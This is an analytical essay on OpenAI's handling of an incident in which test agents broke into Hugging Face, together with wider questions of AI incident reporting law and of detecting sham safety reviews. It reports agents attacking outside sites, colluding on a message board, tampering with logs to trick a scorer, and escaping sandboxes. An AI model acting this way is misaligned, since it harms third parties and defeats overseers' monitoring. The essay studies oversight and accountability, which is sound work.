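OpenAI would not have published those facts if it had wanted its inquiry to find nothing. It also conceded in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But it limited the report to technical lessons and left its handling of the warnings to a separate, unfinished review. It also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, study the agents' behaviour, but Mission Local says the terms excluded how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. By the end of August, neither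 report had explained who knew about the warnings or why the tests had continued.

The planned corrections address this fault. OpenAI said it was developing a severity scale that would specify which agent behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised cooperation between agents. It would also name the teams that must take part in a response and settle who can pause work, notify victims and approve a restart. If these rules had existed in June, the on-call staff would have had less room to let the test continue. In August many of them were still plans, so they were evidence that OpenAI had diagnosed the fault well, but not yet that it had repaired it.

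On September 4, Reuters revealed another incident, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a small German wiki for programmers. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reported that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier but kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. The agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to the wiki over three months and resisted a moderator's attempts to remove their posts, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*.

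OpenAI first said that it could not respond meaningfully to the researchers' report because it had not had a chance to review it (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026)). It later acknowledged the event as a misalignment incident, meaning that the agents had not behaved as intended. Its first answer was accurate if it referred only to the report, but evasive if officials already knew about the incident. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, asked directly whether OpenAI had tried to cover it up.

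If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI probably knew about the wiki when it published its technical report on August 26. The report did not mention it, although the wiki's moderator needed to know who was making the edits and the public had reason to think that OpenAI was now being open about such cases. The omission did not make the report false, because the report was about a different incident, and it did not clearly contradict the company's July statement that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. Still, it is the best evidence in this timeline that OpenAI put off notifying people until outsiders got involved.

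Five days later, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). OpenAI did report one incident before outsiders found it. On July 20, the day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that OpenAI had paused that model.

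### Why SB 53 may not have required a report

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reported that the law also did not cover the German wiki incident or similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

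The main reason is that three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as an injury or very large financial damage. This was deliberate. A California Assembly analysis lists an amendment to the bill that narrowed certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

The fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its own developer, is harder to rule out. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought the break-in might meet each of the category's elements individually but doubted that it met all of them together.

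The law's exclusion covers only a test designed to elicit the deception in question. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether agents would deceive the company or attack a stranger. Arnold and Llerena's reading is therefore more persuasive than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, so it was uncertain whether they had deceived OpenAI. A month later, METR and Redwood Research told Fortune that the agents had run a large project to tamper with their own activity logs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Their account makes it much easier to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI, but it came out after Snow had given the state's view.

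OpenAI would still have a reasonable defence. The agents tampered with the logs to fool the test's automatic scorer, which is arguably not one of the developer's "controls or monitoring". The incident must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and whether it did is open to dispute. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy, because the break-in caused limited financial harm and fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage the law describes. However, OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. It is not clear that a report was required, but the question is closer than Snow's answer suggests.

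A developer can therefore have a serious loss of control and tell the state nothing without breaking a reporting rule. Its staff would not need to understate the severity, because the legal definition already excludes most events that harm nobody. So the lack of a report to the state is almost no evidence about whether a company's incident process is working. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

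One argument for a narrow definition is that a flood of trivial reports could bury the important ones. The Office of Emergency Services also said that lawmakers did not intend the law to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Arnold and Llerena answer that the state could reasonably ask for many more reports, because each currently requires little more than a date and a short summary. Their definition would include loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and any unexpected event that reveals dangerous abilities or a security failure.

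They also warn that reporting duties can discourage developers from looking for problems. If a duty applies only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do it badly or not at all. SB 53's 15-day deadline has a similar weakness because it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring finds and reports less. A wider definition would help only if the law also required developers to look for incidents. In August, OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring during training and testing.

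### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. On November 16, he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) sets out the main allegations.

California says OpenAI officials told it that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks* (Katz, 2026) describes these events as escapes from containment. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a loss of control, which might include both an agent opening a forbidden web page and one breaking into a company. If most of the cases were minor, the total mainly shows that OpenAI was keeping count, but if even a few resembled the Hugging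 Face break-in, the public has been told too little.

The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored its own policies. It alleges in its complaint that the company assured the public that it had strong safeguards while it kept testing, despite evidence that its protections could not contain the models. Bonta's office said that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in an environment that was flawed and open to attack. According to the complaint, the company also ignored obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

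Staff investigated the June alert and responders took a system offline in July, so "ignored" is too strong for part of this record. The allegation about knowledge is the important one. OpenAI certainly knew by July 5 that agents had taken over an internal system, but the state would also need to show that someone in charge knew, when the tests restarted, that the environment was still unsafe. The public evidence does not show this. OpenAI says that it had fixed the problem it had found and that its leaders did not understand the rest.

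The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint says the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If accurate, this would help explain how the state could know the number of incidents but not their severity. It would not show that the company's internal process was a pretence, because a company that expects a lawsuit has ordinary legal reasons to hand over as little as it can.

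Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and unlawful business practices, and under public nuisance law. Neither is specific to AI, so the state does not have to show that the break-in fits SB 53's definition of an incident. Bonta wants the court to stop the alleged practices, restore money that people and organisations lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, although it could count violations in other ways. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more to the company.

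OpenAI replied in a statement to CNBC, quoted by Smalley, that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. It listed its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards in its research systems, and a new framework for identifying and disclosing misalignment. It said that every major AI developer had identified the same problem and that the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out. It added that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

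The record supports much of this list. OpenAI did publish a detailed report and notify JFrog, Hugging Face and others. But nearly everything on the list happened after the break-in, whereas the state's most serious allegations concern what the company knew and did before it. The reply also does not explain the delay over the German wiki. The complaint that OpenAI is being singled out has some merit, because other developers have had similar incidents, but that does not justify how OpenAI handled its own.

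No court had tested the complaint's claims when Bonta filed it, so the figure of 80, the disregard of policy and the obstruction are allegations. The warnings in May, June and early July are facts that OpenAI itself has published.

### Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

Axios reported that in the weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The timing suggests that OpenAI's case prompted them to look for similar incidents or to be more open about them, but it doesn't prove either.

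Anthropic had already disclosed one escape. In April, according to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model succeeded, then also found a way to reach the wider internet.

An escape like this is fairly easy for a company to disclose, because the researcher had asked for it. Admitting that a model has hacked someone else's system is harder, so the later disclosures are better evidence that Anthropic will report unwelcome findings. They would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had made them before OpenAI's case became public.

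OpenAI has published dated evidence that staff noticed warnings and let tests continue, which makes its process look worse than that of any company that has published less. Such evidence is a poor basis for ranking developers because it penalises those that publish more.

Companies that had disclosed nothing were even harder to judge. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind and others did not mean they had avoided them. Meta's own disclosure a few weeks later confirmed this.

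## Inferring a sham from the record

Outsiders usually see only that a developer reviewed a model and then released it. Sham reviews and safe models both produce a run of passes, so simple probability helps in working out how much weight to give such a record and which other evidence deserves more.

### What one pass is worth

Suppose that one new model in five is unsafe, and that a genuine review stops 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. These numbers are invented, as are the others in the calculations that build on them. Out of 100 models, the review stops 16 of the 20 unsafe ones and 8 of the 80 safe ones, and passes the other 76. Four of those 76 are unsafe, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to about 5%.

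A sham review passes all 100 models, including the 20 unsafe ones, so a model that passes still has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Anyone who mistakes the sham for a genuine review will underestimate that chance by a factor of almost four.

A pass is informative because the review stops unsafe models much more often than safe ones. If one in five models were unsafe, a review that stopped half of all models at random would look strict, but one in five of the models it passed would still be unsafe. A developer that often stops releases therefore deserves credit only if it stops the models with the worse findings.

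### What a run of passes is worth

The same reasoning can be applied to the review itself. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks at the record, that the review is a sham, and let r be the share of releases that a genuine review would stop. A sham is certain to produce n passes in a row. A genuine review does so with probability (1 − r)^n, if each release is independent of the others. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability of a sham after n straight passes is

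p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − r)^n)

If p is 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Passes in a row | If a genuine review stops 24% of releases | If a genuine review stops 5% of releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 21% |
| 5 | 50% | 24% |
| 10 | 80% | 29% |
| 20 | 98% | 41% |

The 24% rate comes from the earlier example, in which a genuine review stopped 24 of 100 models. At that rate, ten passes in a row look very suspicious. But if engineers usually fix problems before the formal review, a genuine review may stop few models. If it stops only 5% (r = 0.05), five passes in a row raise the probability of a sham from 20% to just 24%, and it takes about 27 to reach 50%.

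An outsider rarely knows which column applies. Someone who thought the two stop rates equally likely would put the probability of a sham at 43% after ten passes. The result also depends on p, the starting probability of a sham. At the higher stop rate, lowering p from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces the probability after ten passes from 80% to 45%. Releases are also not independent, because a developer's models are often closely related. If one is safe, the next probably is too, which makes a run of passes less surprising from a genuine review.

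In this formula, each further pass makes a sham slightly more likely, so a clean record alone is weak evidence of a sham and no evidence of a genuine review.

A long run of passes can therefore make each new pass less reassuring. With p at 0.2 and r at 0.24, a model that gets the developer's first pass has about a 9% chance of being unsafe. If the developer passes ten times in a row, the tenth model has about a 17% chance, because the run of passes makes it more likely that the review is a sham. This calculation assumes that the observer is sure one model in five is unsafe. In practice, ten passes would also suggest that this developer's models are safer than that.

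A more serious limitation is that the formula counts any review that never stops a release as a sham, even an honest one that could not have found anything.

### Reviews that cannot reveal a problem

Regulators typically assume that an activity which demonstrates safety would have revealed any danger. Rae and Alexander call the failure of this assumption "probative blindness". On their account, people carry out a specific safety activity that they intend or believe will provide new information, but it doesn't change what the organisation believes. In the calculation, the activity reassures everyone but leaves the chance of danger at 20%, the same as before.

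Another example is a test of the Boeing 787's batteries. In November 2006 their manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one battery cell to cause a short circuit. From this single documented test, it concluded that a failure in one cell would not spread to the others. But it had used a development unit instead of the final design, and had not tested at the battery's maximum operating temperature. Thales, which designed the battery subsystem, relied on GS Yuasa's figures. Boeing relied on Thales's analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's.

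The resulting safety assessment put the likelihood of a cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. Two batteries failed in the first 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of even one such failure in that time would have been about 5 in a million. Four organisations had approved the batteries, but all four relied on the same inadequate test, so their approvals were not independent evidence. An AI developer's approvals have the same weakness if an advisory group, the leadership and a board committee all rely on one set of test results.

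Sometimes an activity does reveal a problem, and people explain it away. In 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. During the flight, engineers had estimated the damage with a software tool called Crater, which indicated that the damage was dangerous. The team believed the tool overestimated damage and judged the damage acceptable. It had also asked for images of the wing to reduce the uncertainty, but nobody passed the request on. Managers wanted the engineers to prove that the strike was dangerous, instead of asking for proof that the shuttle was safe.

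It helps to check who bears the burden of proof in a safety review. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached a critical threshold. A review is much weaker if the developer releases a model unless reviewers can prove it dangerous, even if the tests are identical.

Rae and Alexander warn that people can recognise the ways an activity fails to reveal problems only in hindsight. A developer can still write down beforehand what result would count as a failure and who would have to act on it. American investigators criticised the lack of objective criteria for inspecting the 787's batteries. A review probably can't produce a failing result if nobody can describe one in advance.

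An honest review can be as uninformative as a sham, so evidence that a review was empty is not evidence that anyone was pretending.

### Signs that separate sham from sincere reviews

A sign is useful if it is much more common in sham reviews than in genuine ones, or the reverse. The ratio of the two frequencies measures how useful it is. In the first example, an ordinary pass has a ratio of only 1.3, because a sham review always passes the model and a genuine one passes it 76% of the time. Nobody outside the companies knows the real frequencies for other signs, so ranking them is a matter of judgement.

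Planted test cases are probably the best evidence, because they do not depend on a dangerous model happening to come along. An audit team could submit an old model version with a known dangerous ability, without telling the reviewers what it is, and see whether anyone stops it. Similarly, a battery with known debris inside would have quickly shown that GS Yuasa's scanners missed debris. Companies already run tests like this on their misconduct hotlines. The U.S. Department of Justice suggests that prosecutors ask whether a company tests its hotline, for example by tracking a report from start to finish.

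In the invented example, a sham review misses every planted case and a genuine one misses one in five. A single miss therefore raises the probability of a sham from 20% to 56%, about as much as six ordinary passes at the higher stop rate. The miss could still be innocent, because good reviewers sometimes miss things or because the planted model was unlike any real danger. A second miss would strengthen the case for a sham unless both came from the same gap in the tests. The exercise also has to test what happens after reviewers catch the planted model, so it must continue until someone with the power to stop the release either stops it or lets it proceed.

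Releases that a developer altered after a finding are stronger evidence of a genuine review than their absence is of a sham. Suppose that even a sham stops 2% of releases, for show or for commercial reasons. A genuine review that stops 24% is twelve times as likely to stop any given release, so one stop lowers the probability of a sham from 20% to about 2%. If a genuine review stops only 5%, the probability falls to about 9%. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra therefore deserves more weight than a long series of approvals.

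If a developer has never altered a release after a formal review, the innocent explanation is that its engineers fixed the problems earlier. In that case, there should be test results from earlier versions, requests for changes, and later results showing that the changes worked. A developer with many such records looks sincere, while the innocent explanation is less plausible for one with none.

The dates of reports and decisions can rule out influence. If nobody had started a report when leaders approved the release, it cannot have affected their decision. Before the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion, laboratories tested the cement for the well four times. The first three tests found it unstable, but staff blamed the tests. The fourth finished only after the crew had pumped the cement into the well, so its result could not have affected the decision to use it.

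Paperwork written after a decision often has an innocent explanation. Reviewers may brief leaders in person and write the formal report afterwards, so investigators should look for notes or messages from before the decision. An early report doesn't prove that the review was genuine, because leaders may have ignored it.

Dates are useful only if the company keeps its records. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes a memorandum that Attorney General Todd Blanche issued on December 3, 2026. The memorandum directs federal prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records permit a reliable account of the instructions, decisions and warnings around its use of AI, but it does not require any particular way of keeping records. The department's 2024 guidance also has prosecutors ask which messaging apps employees use for business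 and what the apps' settings delete. If managers decide on launches in disappearing messages, an honest company loses the evidence that would clear it.

Whether an organisation completes its corrective actions is a somewhat weaker sign. One that never finishes them may not care about them, but a high completion rate can mislead. Foam had damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles long before *Columbia*'s last flight. After one flight with the worst tile damage seen until then, NASA recorded the event in a hazard report and closed it as an "accepted risk", so the item was complete on paper. Years later, officials relied on that report when they cleared the shuttle to fly again.

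It matters how an item was closed and whether anyone tested the repair. An open item may be difficult to fix, and accepting a small risk can be the right decision. A sincere developer should be able to name who accepted the risk and give the reasons. If the same person accepts every risk whose fix would delay a launch, the reasons become harder to believe.

Scores that cluster just inside a limit are suspicious, but they have several causes. One is what Rae and Alexander call "double dipping", which means repeating a test until it gives a favourable result. A model with a 30% chance of passing a noisy test on each try has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five tries. Another is selective counting. Before a shuttle flight in 2002, a briefing gave a 99% chance that no foam would break off from a certain area. The calculation left out several known losses and treated flights without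 a record as flights without a loss. Investigators later put the chance of a loss at about 10%.

The innocent explanation for a cluster of scores just under a limit is that engineers work on a model until it meets the limit and then move on. Outsiders also see mainly the models that a developer released, so failing scores will be missing even from an honest record. A single score, such as the 49% that Grok 4.1 Thinking scored against xAI's limit of 50%, is not a cluster. The full list of test runs would help show whether a developer kept trying until it passed, and testing the model on new questions would show whether the improvement was real.

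Reviewers' resources and formal powers are the weakest of these signs. The Nimrod safety case was well funded, and a small company may have only two reviewers because it has only thirty staff. A power to stop launches may exist only on paper, and the lack of one does not prove a sham. Resources are more informative when reviewers asked for something specific and a manager refused, because the refusal shows what the manager knew.

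Several signs together make a stronger case, but multiplying their likelihood ratios would usually overstate it, because the signs often share a cause. For instance, a rushed schedule can produce late reports, unfinished repairs and exhausted reviewers, and the schedule may be the result of bad planning rather than a sham.

### The Justice Department's three questions

American prosecutors conducting a criminal investigation of a company have to decide whether its compliance programme was real. The Justice Department's guidance on weighing this kind of evidence dates from 2017, and the department updated it on September 23, 2024 (Good, Dunn and colleagues, 2024, *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*). The prosecutors' decision can affect whether they bring charges, how large a penalty they seek, and whether they require an outside monitor. JD Supra's *DOJ Announces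 Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes effective programmes as still central to getting a favourable outcome.

The guidance of the U.S. Department of Justice is organised around three questions:

1. Is the programme well designed?
2. Is the company applying it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and power for it to function?
3. Does it work in practice?

The department warns that its detailed questions are neither a checklist nor a formula. Prosecutors consider the programme both as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they decide on charges. A company that repairs its programme after an incident can therefore get credit for the repair, but the repair does not show that the programme worked before.

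The December 2026 memorandum applies this approach to advanced AI, which the US government now calls "Super Intelligence". The Department of Justice (2026) says that prosecutors will use the memorandum to evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use such systems. An official who helps lead the department's AI task force recommended limiting what AI agents are authorised to do, monitoring their effects in real time and welcoming independent testing. Smalley (2026) writes in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memorandum creates no new legal obligations, and that prosecutors may give credit for a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct.

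The department wrote the three questions for crimes, but they also work for safety reviews. Suppose Fenwick, an invented developer that sells coding agents, has passed twelve models in a row. If a genuine review would stop 5% of its releases, those passes raise the probability of a sham from 20% to 32%, which isn't enough to conclude whether the review is genuine.

Parts of Fenwick's review look well designed. Its safety framework has numerical thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and names the executive who decides on releases. The guidance's criteria also include whether a programme suits the company's line of business and whether the company learns from the troubles of others. Fenwick's agents work for hours inside customers' computer systems, but its reviewers test them only in short conversations. Fenwick also did not change its tests after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging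 Face. The review could easily miss the most likely danger, though so far the evidence suggests poor judgement more than pretence.

The evidence on resources and good faith is worse. In March, the reviewers asked for two more weeks and an outside laboratory to test the next model's hacking abilities. The executive refused both because the company had already announced the launch date. The same executive runs sales and decides the reviewers' bonuses. Under the guidance, prosecutors should consider refusals like this one, as well as whom the compliance staff report to and who sets their pay. The refusal suggests that the launch date mattered more than the test results, but the executive may have sincerely thought that the existing tests were enough.

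To test whether the review works in practice, Fenwick's internal auditors plant an old model known to write working cyberattacks. The reviewers identify the danger within two days and describe it clearly on page 31 of their report. The executive reads a one-page summary, which mentions "some residual cyber considerations", and approves the release. The auditors end the exercise before the model is released.

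Prosecutors treat detection as a strong sign of a working programme when it allows the company to correct the problem in time. Here the reviewers were good at their job, but their work did not lead to a timely correction. Rae and Alexander found a similar loss of information in the Australian home insulation scheme. Industry representatives had told officials about deaths in New Zealand involving foil insulation, but summaries reduced the safety discussions to short items about training. Officials left workplace safety out of the project's risk register.

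Fenwick carries out its reviews and cites them in its system cards. The exercise is also good evidence that warnings of this kind do not influence its release decisions, because a serious one had no effect. None of this shows that the executive knew or did not care. The three questions cannot settle that, because they mainly test whether a programme is effective, and a sincere but badly run programme could fail all three.

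Evidence of knowledge has to come from elsewhere. Smalley reports that, under the December memorandum, unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable, and that prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness. Willful blindness means, roughly, deliberately avoiding a fact one suspects. It is narrower than indifference, since an indifferent executive may not suspect anything.

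Suppose the auditors tell Fenwick's executive on May 4 exactly how the warning was lost. If the executive starts reading the full findings and delays a launch because of them, Fenwick had a broken procedure and repaired it. But if the executive approves two more models based on the same kind of summary, and tells customers that each passed a rigorous review, the executive can no longer plead ignorance for those two releases. The auditors' dated report is then better evidence of performative compliance than the twelve passes.

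## What outside reviewers and insiders can establish

Showing that a safety review was a sham requires evidence that its findings could not have changed the decision, and that a person in charge knew this or did not care. Very little public evidence comes close to showing either. Scorecards are based on what companies publish, auditors may see internal records and question staff, and employees sometimes know what a manager heard and did. People closer to the decision have better evidence, but there are fewer of them, and most depend on the company for access or a job.

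### Public scorecards

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, publishes a detailed scorecard of safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A developer that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54% overall.

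The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since older industries had decades to develop their practices. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it has since rewritten. Still, one finding that bears directly on performative compliance is that most of the frameworks use discretionary language even for major steps such as pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. If a framework doesn't specify which safety findings should change which decisions, critics will struggle to show that the company ignored a finding.

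Stelling and colleagues graded only the companies' written frameworks, and they acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it has written down. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. They conclude that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a careful company with thin documents from a careless one with good documents. Companies also get credit for describing a process whether or not it is any good, so a developer could score well with capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model.

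Reviewers can still find hints about a developer's conduct by comparing its documents over time. For instance, xAI's draft framework contained some specific capability thresholds among its placeholders. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published that August, left the thresholds out. The sequence is suspicious, but the documents cannot show whether xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4's results.

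In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects including expert testing and the protection of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure whether the companies kept these commitments, using 30 yes-or-no questions and evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

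The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis, partly out of fairness, so that each company controls its own score. This method is reasonable for comparing how open companies are, but it is poor at catching a company that is only pretending to comply. It also treats silence as failure. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, but a company may have good security reasons for not describing its protections.

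The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses broader evidence, drawing on news reports and a company survey as well as published documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. One indicator covers how companies responded to serious incidents, so the index comes closer to measuring conduct than the other two scorecards. But only five companies answered the survey, and the institute cannot verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

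That assumption matters because the experts received their evidence on June 3, 2026, days after an OpenAI team had seen agents using an internal software store as a message board. The experts had no way of knowing about this. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers.

A developer with a sham review would probably do well on all of these scorecards, because it would publish a detailed framework and a full system card to get credit for the review. A low score isn't evidence of a sham either. The scorecards are most useful as a record of what each company has promised, which someone with better access can then check.

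### Compliance reviews and audits

In a compliance review, an outside party examines whether a developer followed its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* compares ways to organise these reviews. The reviewer could be a large accounting firm, a law firm, a security company or an organisation that tests AI models, or several of these together. Reviewers might read only published policies and organisation charts, or also read internal reports, interview staff and inspect code. Afterwards, the company could publish a detailed report or a summary, or disclose only that a review took place.

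These choices largely determine what the review can detect. In the paper's "minimalist" version, an accounting firm examines how the company intends to govern itself. The company announces that the review happened but doesn't publish the result, and it delays nothing if it turns out to have broken its own rules. A sincere company might start with this version because it is cheap, but a company that was only pretending to comply would pass easily. In the "comprehensive" version, subject-matter experts join the accountants, and the team can examine internal records and technical systems. The company then publishes a summary and delays certain development or release steps until it complies in key areas.

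Interviews are probably the most useful part of an outside review for detecting sham compliance. Employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior managers, although they may censor themselves. An interviewer could ask the people who approved a release what result would have stopped it, then check their answers against messages from the time.

Even a thorough compliance review does not establish whether the framework is good enough, which is the subject of an adequacy review. METR did something close to an adequacy review when it examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the dangers of AI automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the public version of the report. Anthropic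 also answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews and explained the differences, so readers can follow how its view developed.

Brundage and colleagues want much broader audits that cover the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions. Their January 2026 proposal would give auditors secure access to the inside of models, training processes, governance records and staff. Auditors would choose their own tests instead of checking the company's, and their conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed. To protect their independence, auditors would disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company they had audited. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

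The proposal grades audits on four levels of assurance. The first matches the best practice of early 2026, when assessors relied heavily on what the company gave them and could draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more confidential information and a broader review of the company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company itself. For now, even a good audit can make sham compliance harder to sustain but cannot rule it out.

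### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into the Hugging Face break-in shows what outsiders can learn on site in a short time. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six concerned the models involved and what the agents did, thought and hid. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed.

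OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, but invited them back twice when they needed better data. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. The extra visits led them to expand and revise their report substantially, so a report based on only two days might have misled readers. OpenAI's willingness to extend the work is also some evidence that it wanted the answers.

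With this material, the investigators could reconstruct much of what had happened. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, and less to steal answers.

The investigators also checked whether OpenAI had given them enough data. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check could not have exposed a deletion from both the messages and the transcripts, because OpenAI had supplied both. The investigators saw no sign that the company had altered the transcripts.

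The investigators could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. There was far too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found errors in Sol's work and could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and its comments led to changes in emphasis and tone. In return, the investigators could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They said it had not, apart from redactions marked in the text, such as some details of how the main model was trained.

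None of the seven questions was about OpenAI's managers. The agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, so the report could explain how agents used a message board but not why staff who knew about the board let the test continue in June. Six more days on the same questions would not have changed that. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) later examined one of the excluded subjects and reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

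### Assessors who stay

An embedded assessor works inside a company for weeks or months and may see a decision before it is final. METR had already tried a lighter arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

Anthropic then went further in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), announcing that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's and comparing them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The comparison is a little generous, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and a bank cannot remove its examiners.

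According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The programme that followed is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A short delay may be sensible if a report describes an unfixed security hole, but a long one could mean that a critical report comes out after the launch it should have informed.

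The scope of each pilot matters as much as the right to publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's work could show that a safety review could not have returned a bad result, but neither pilot is designed to show whether OpenAI's leaders act on the results.

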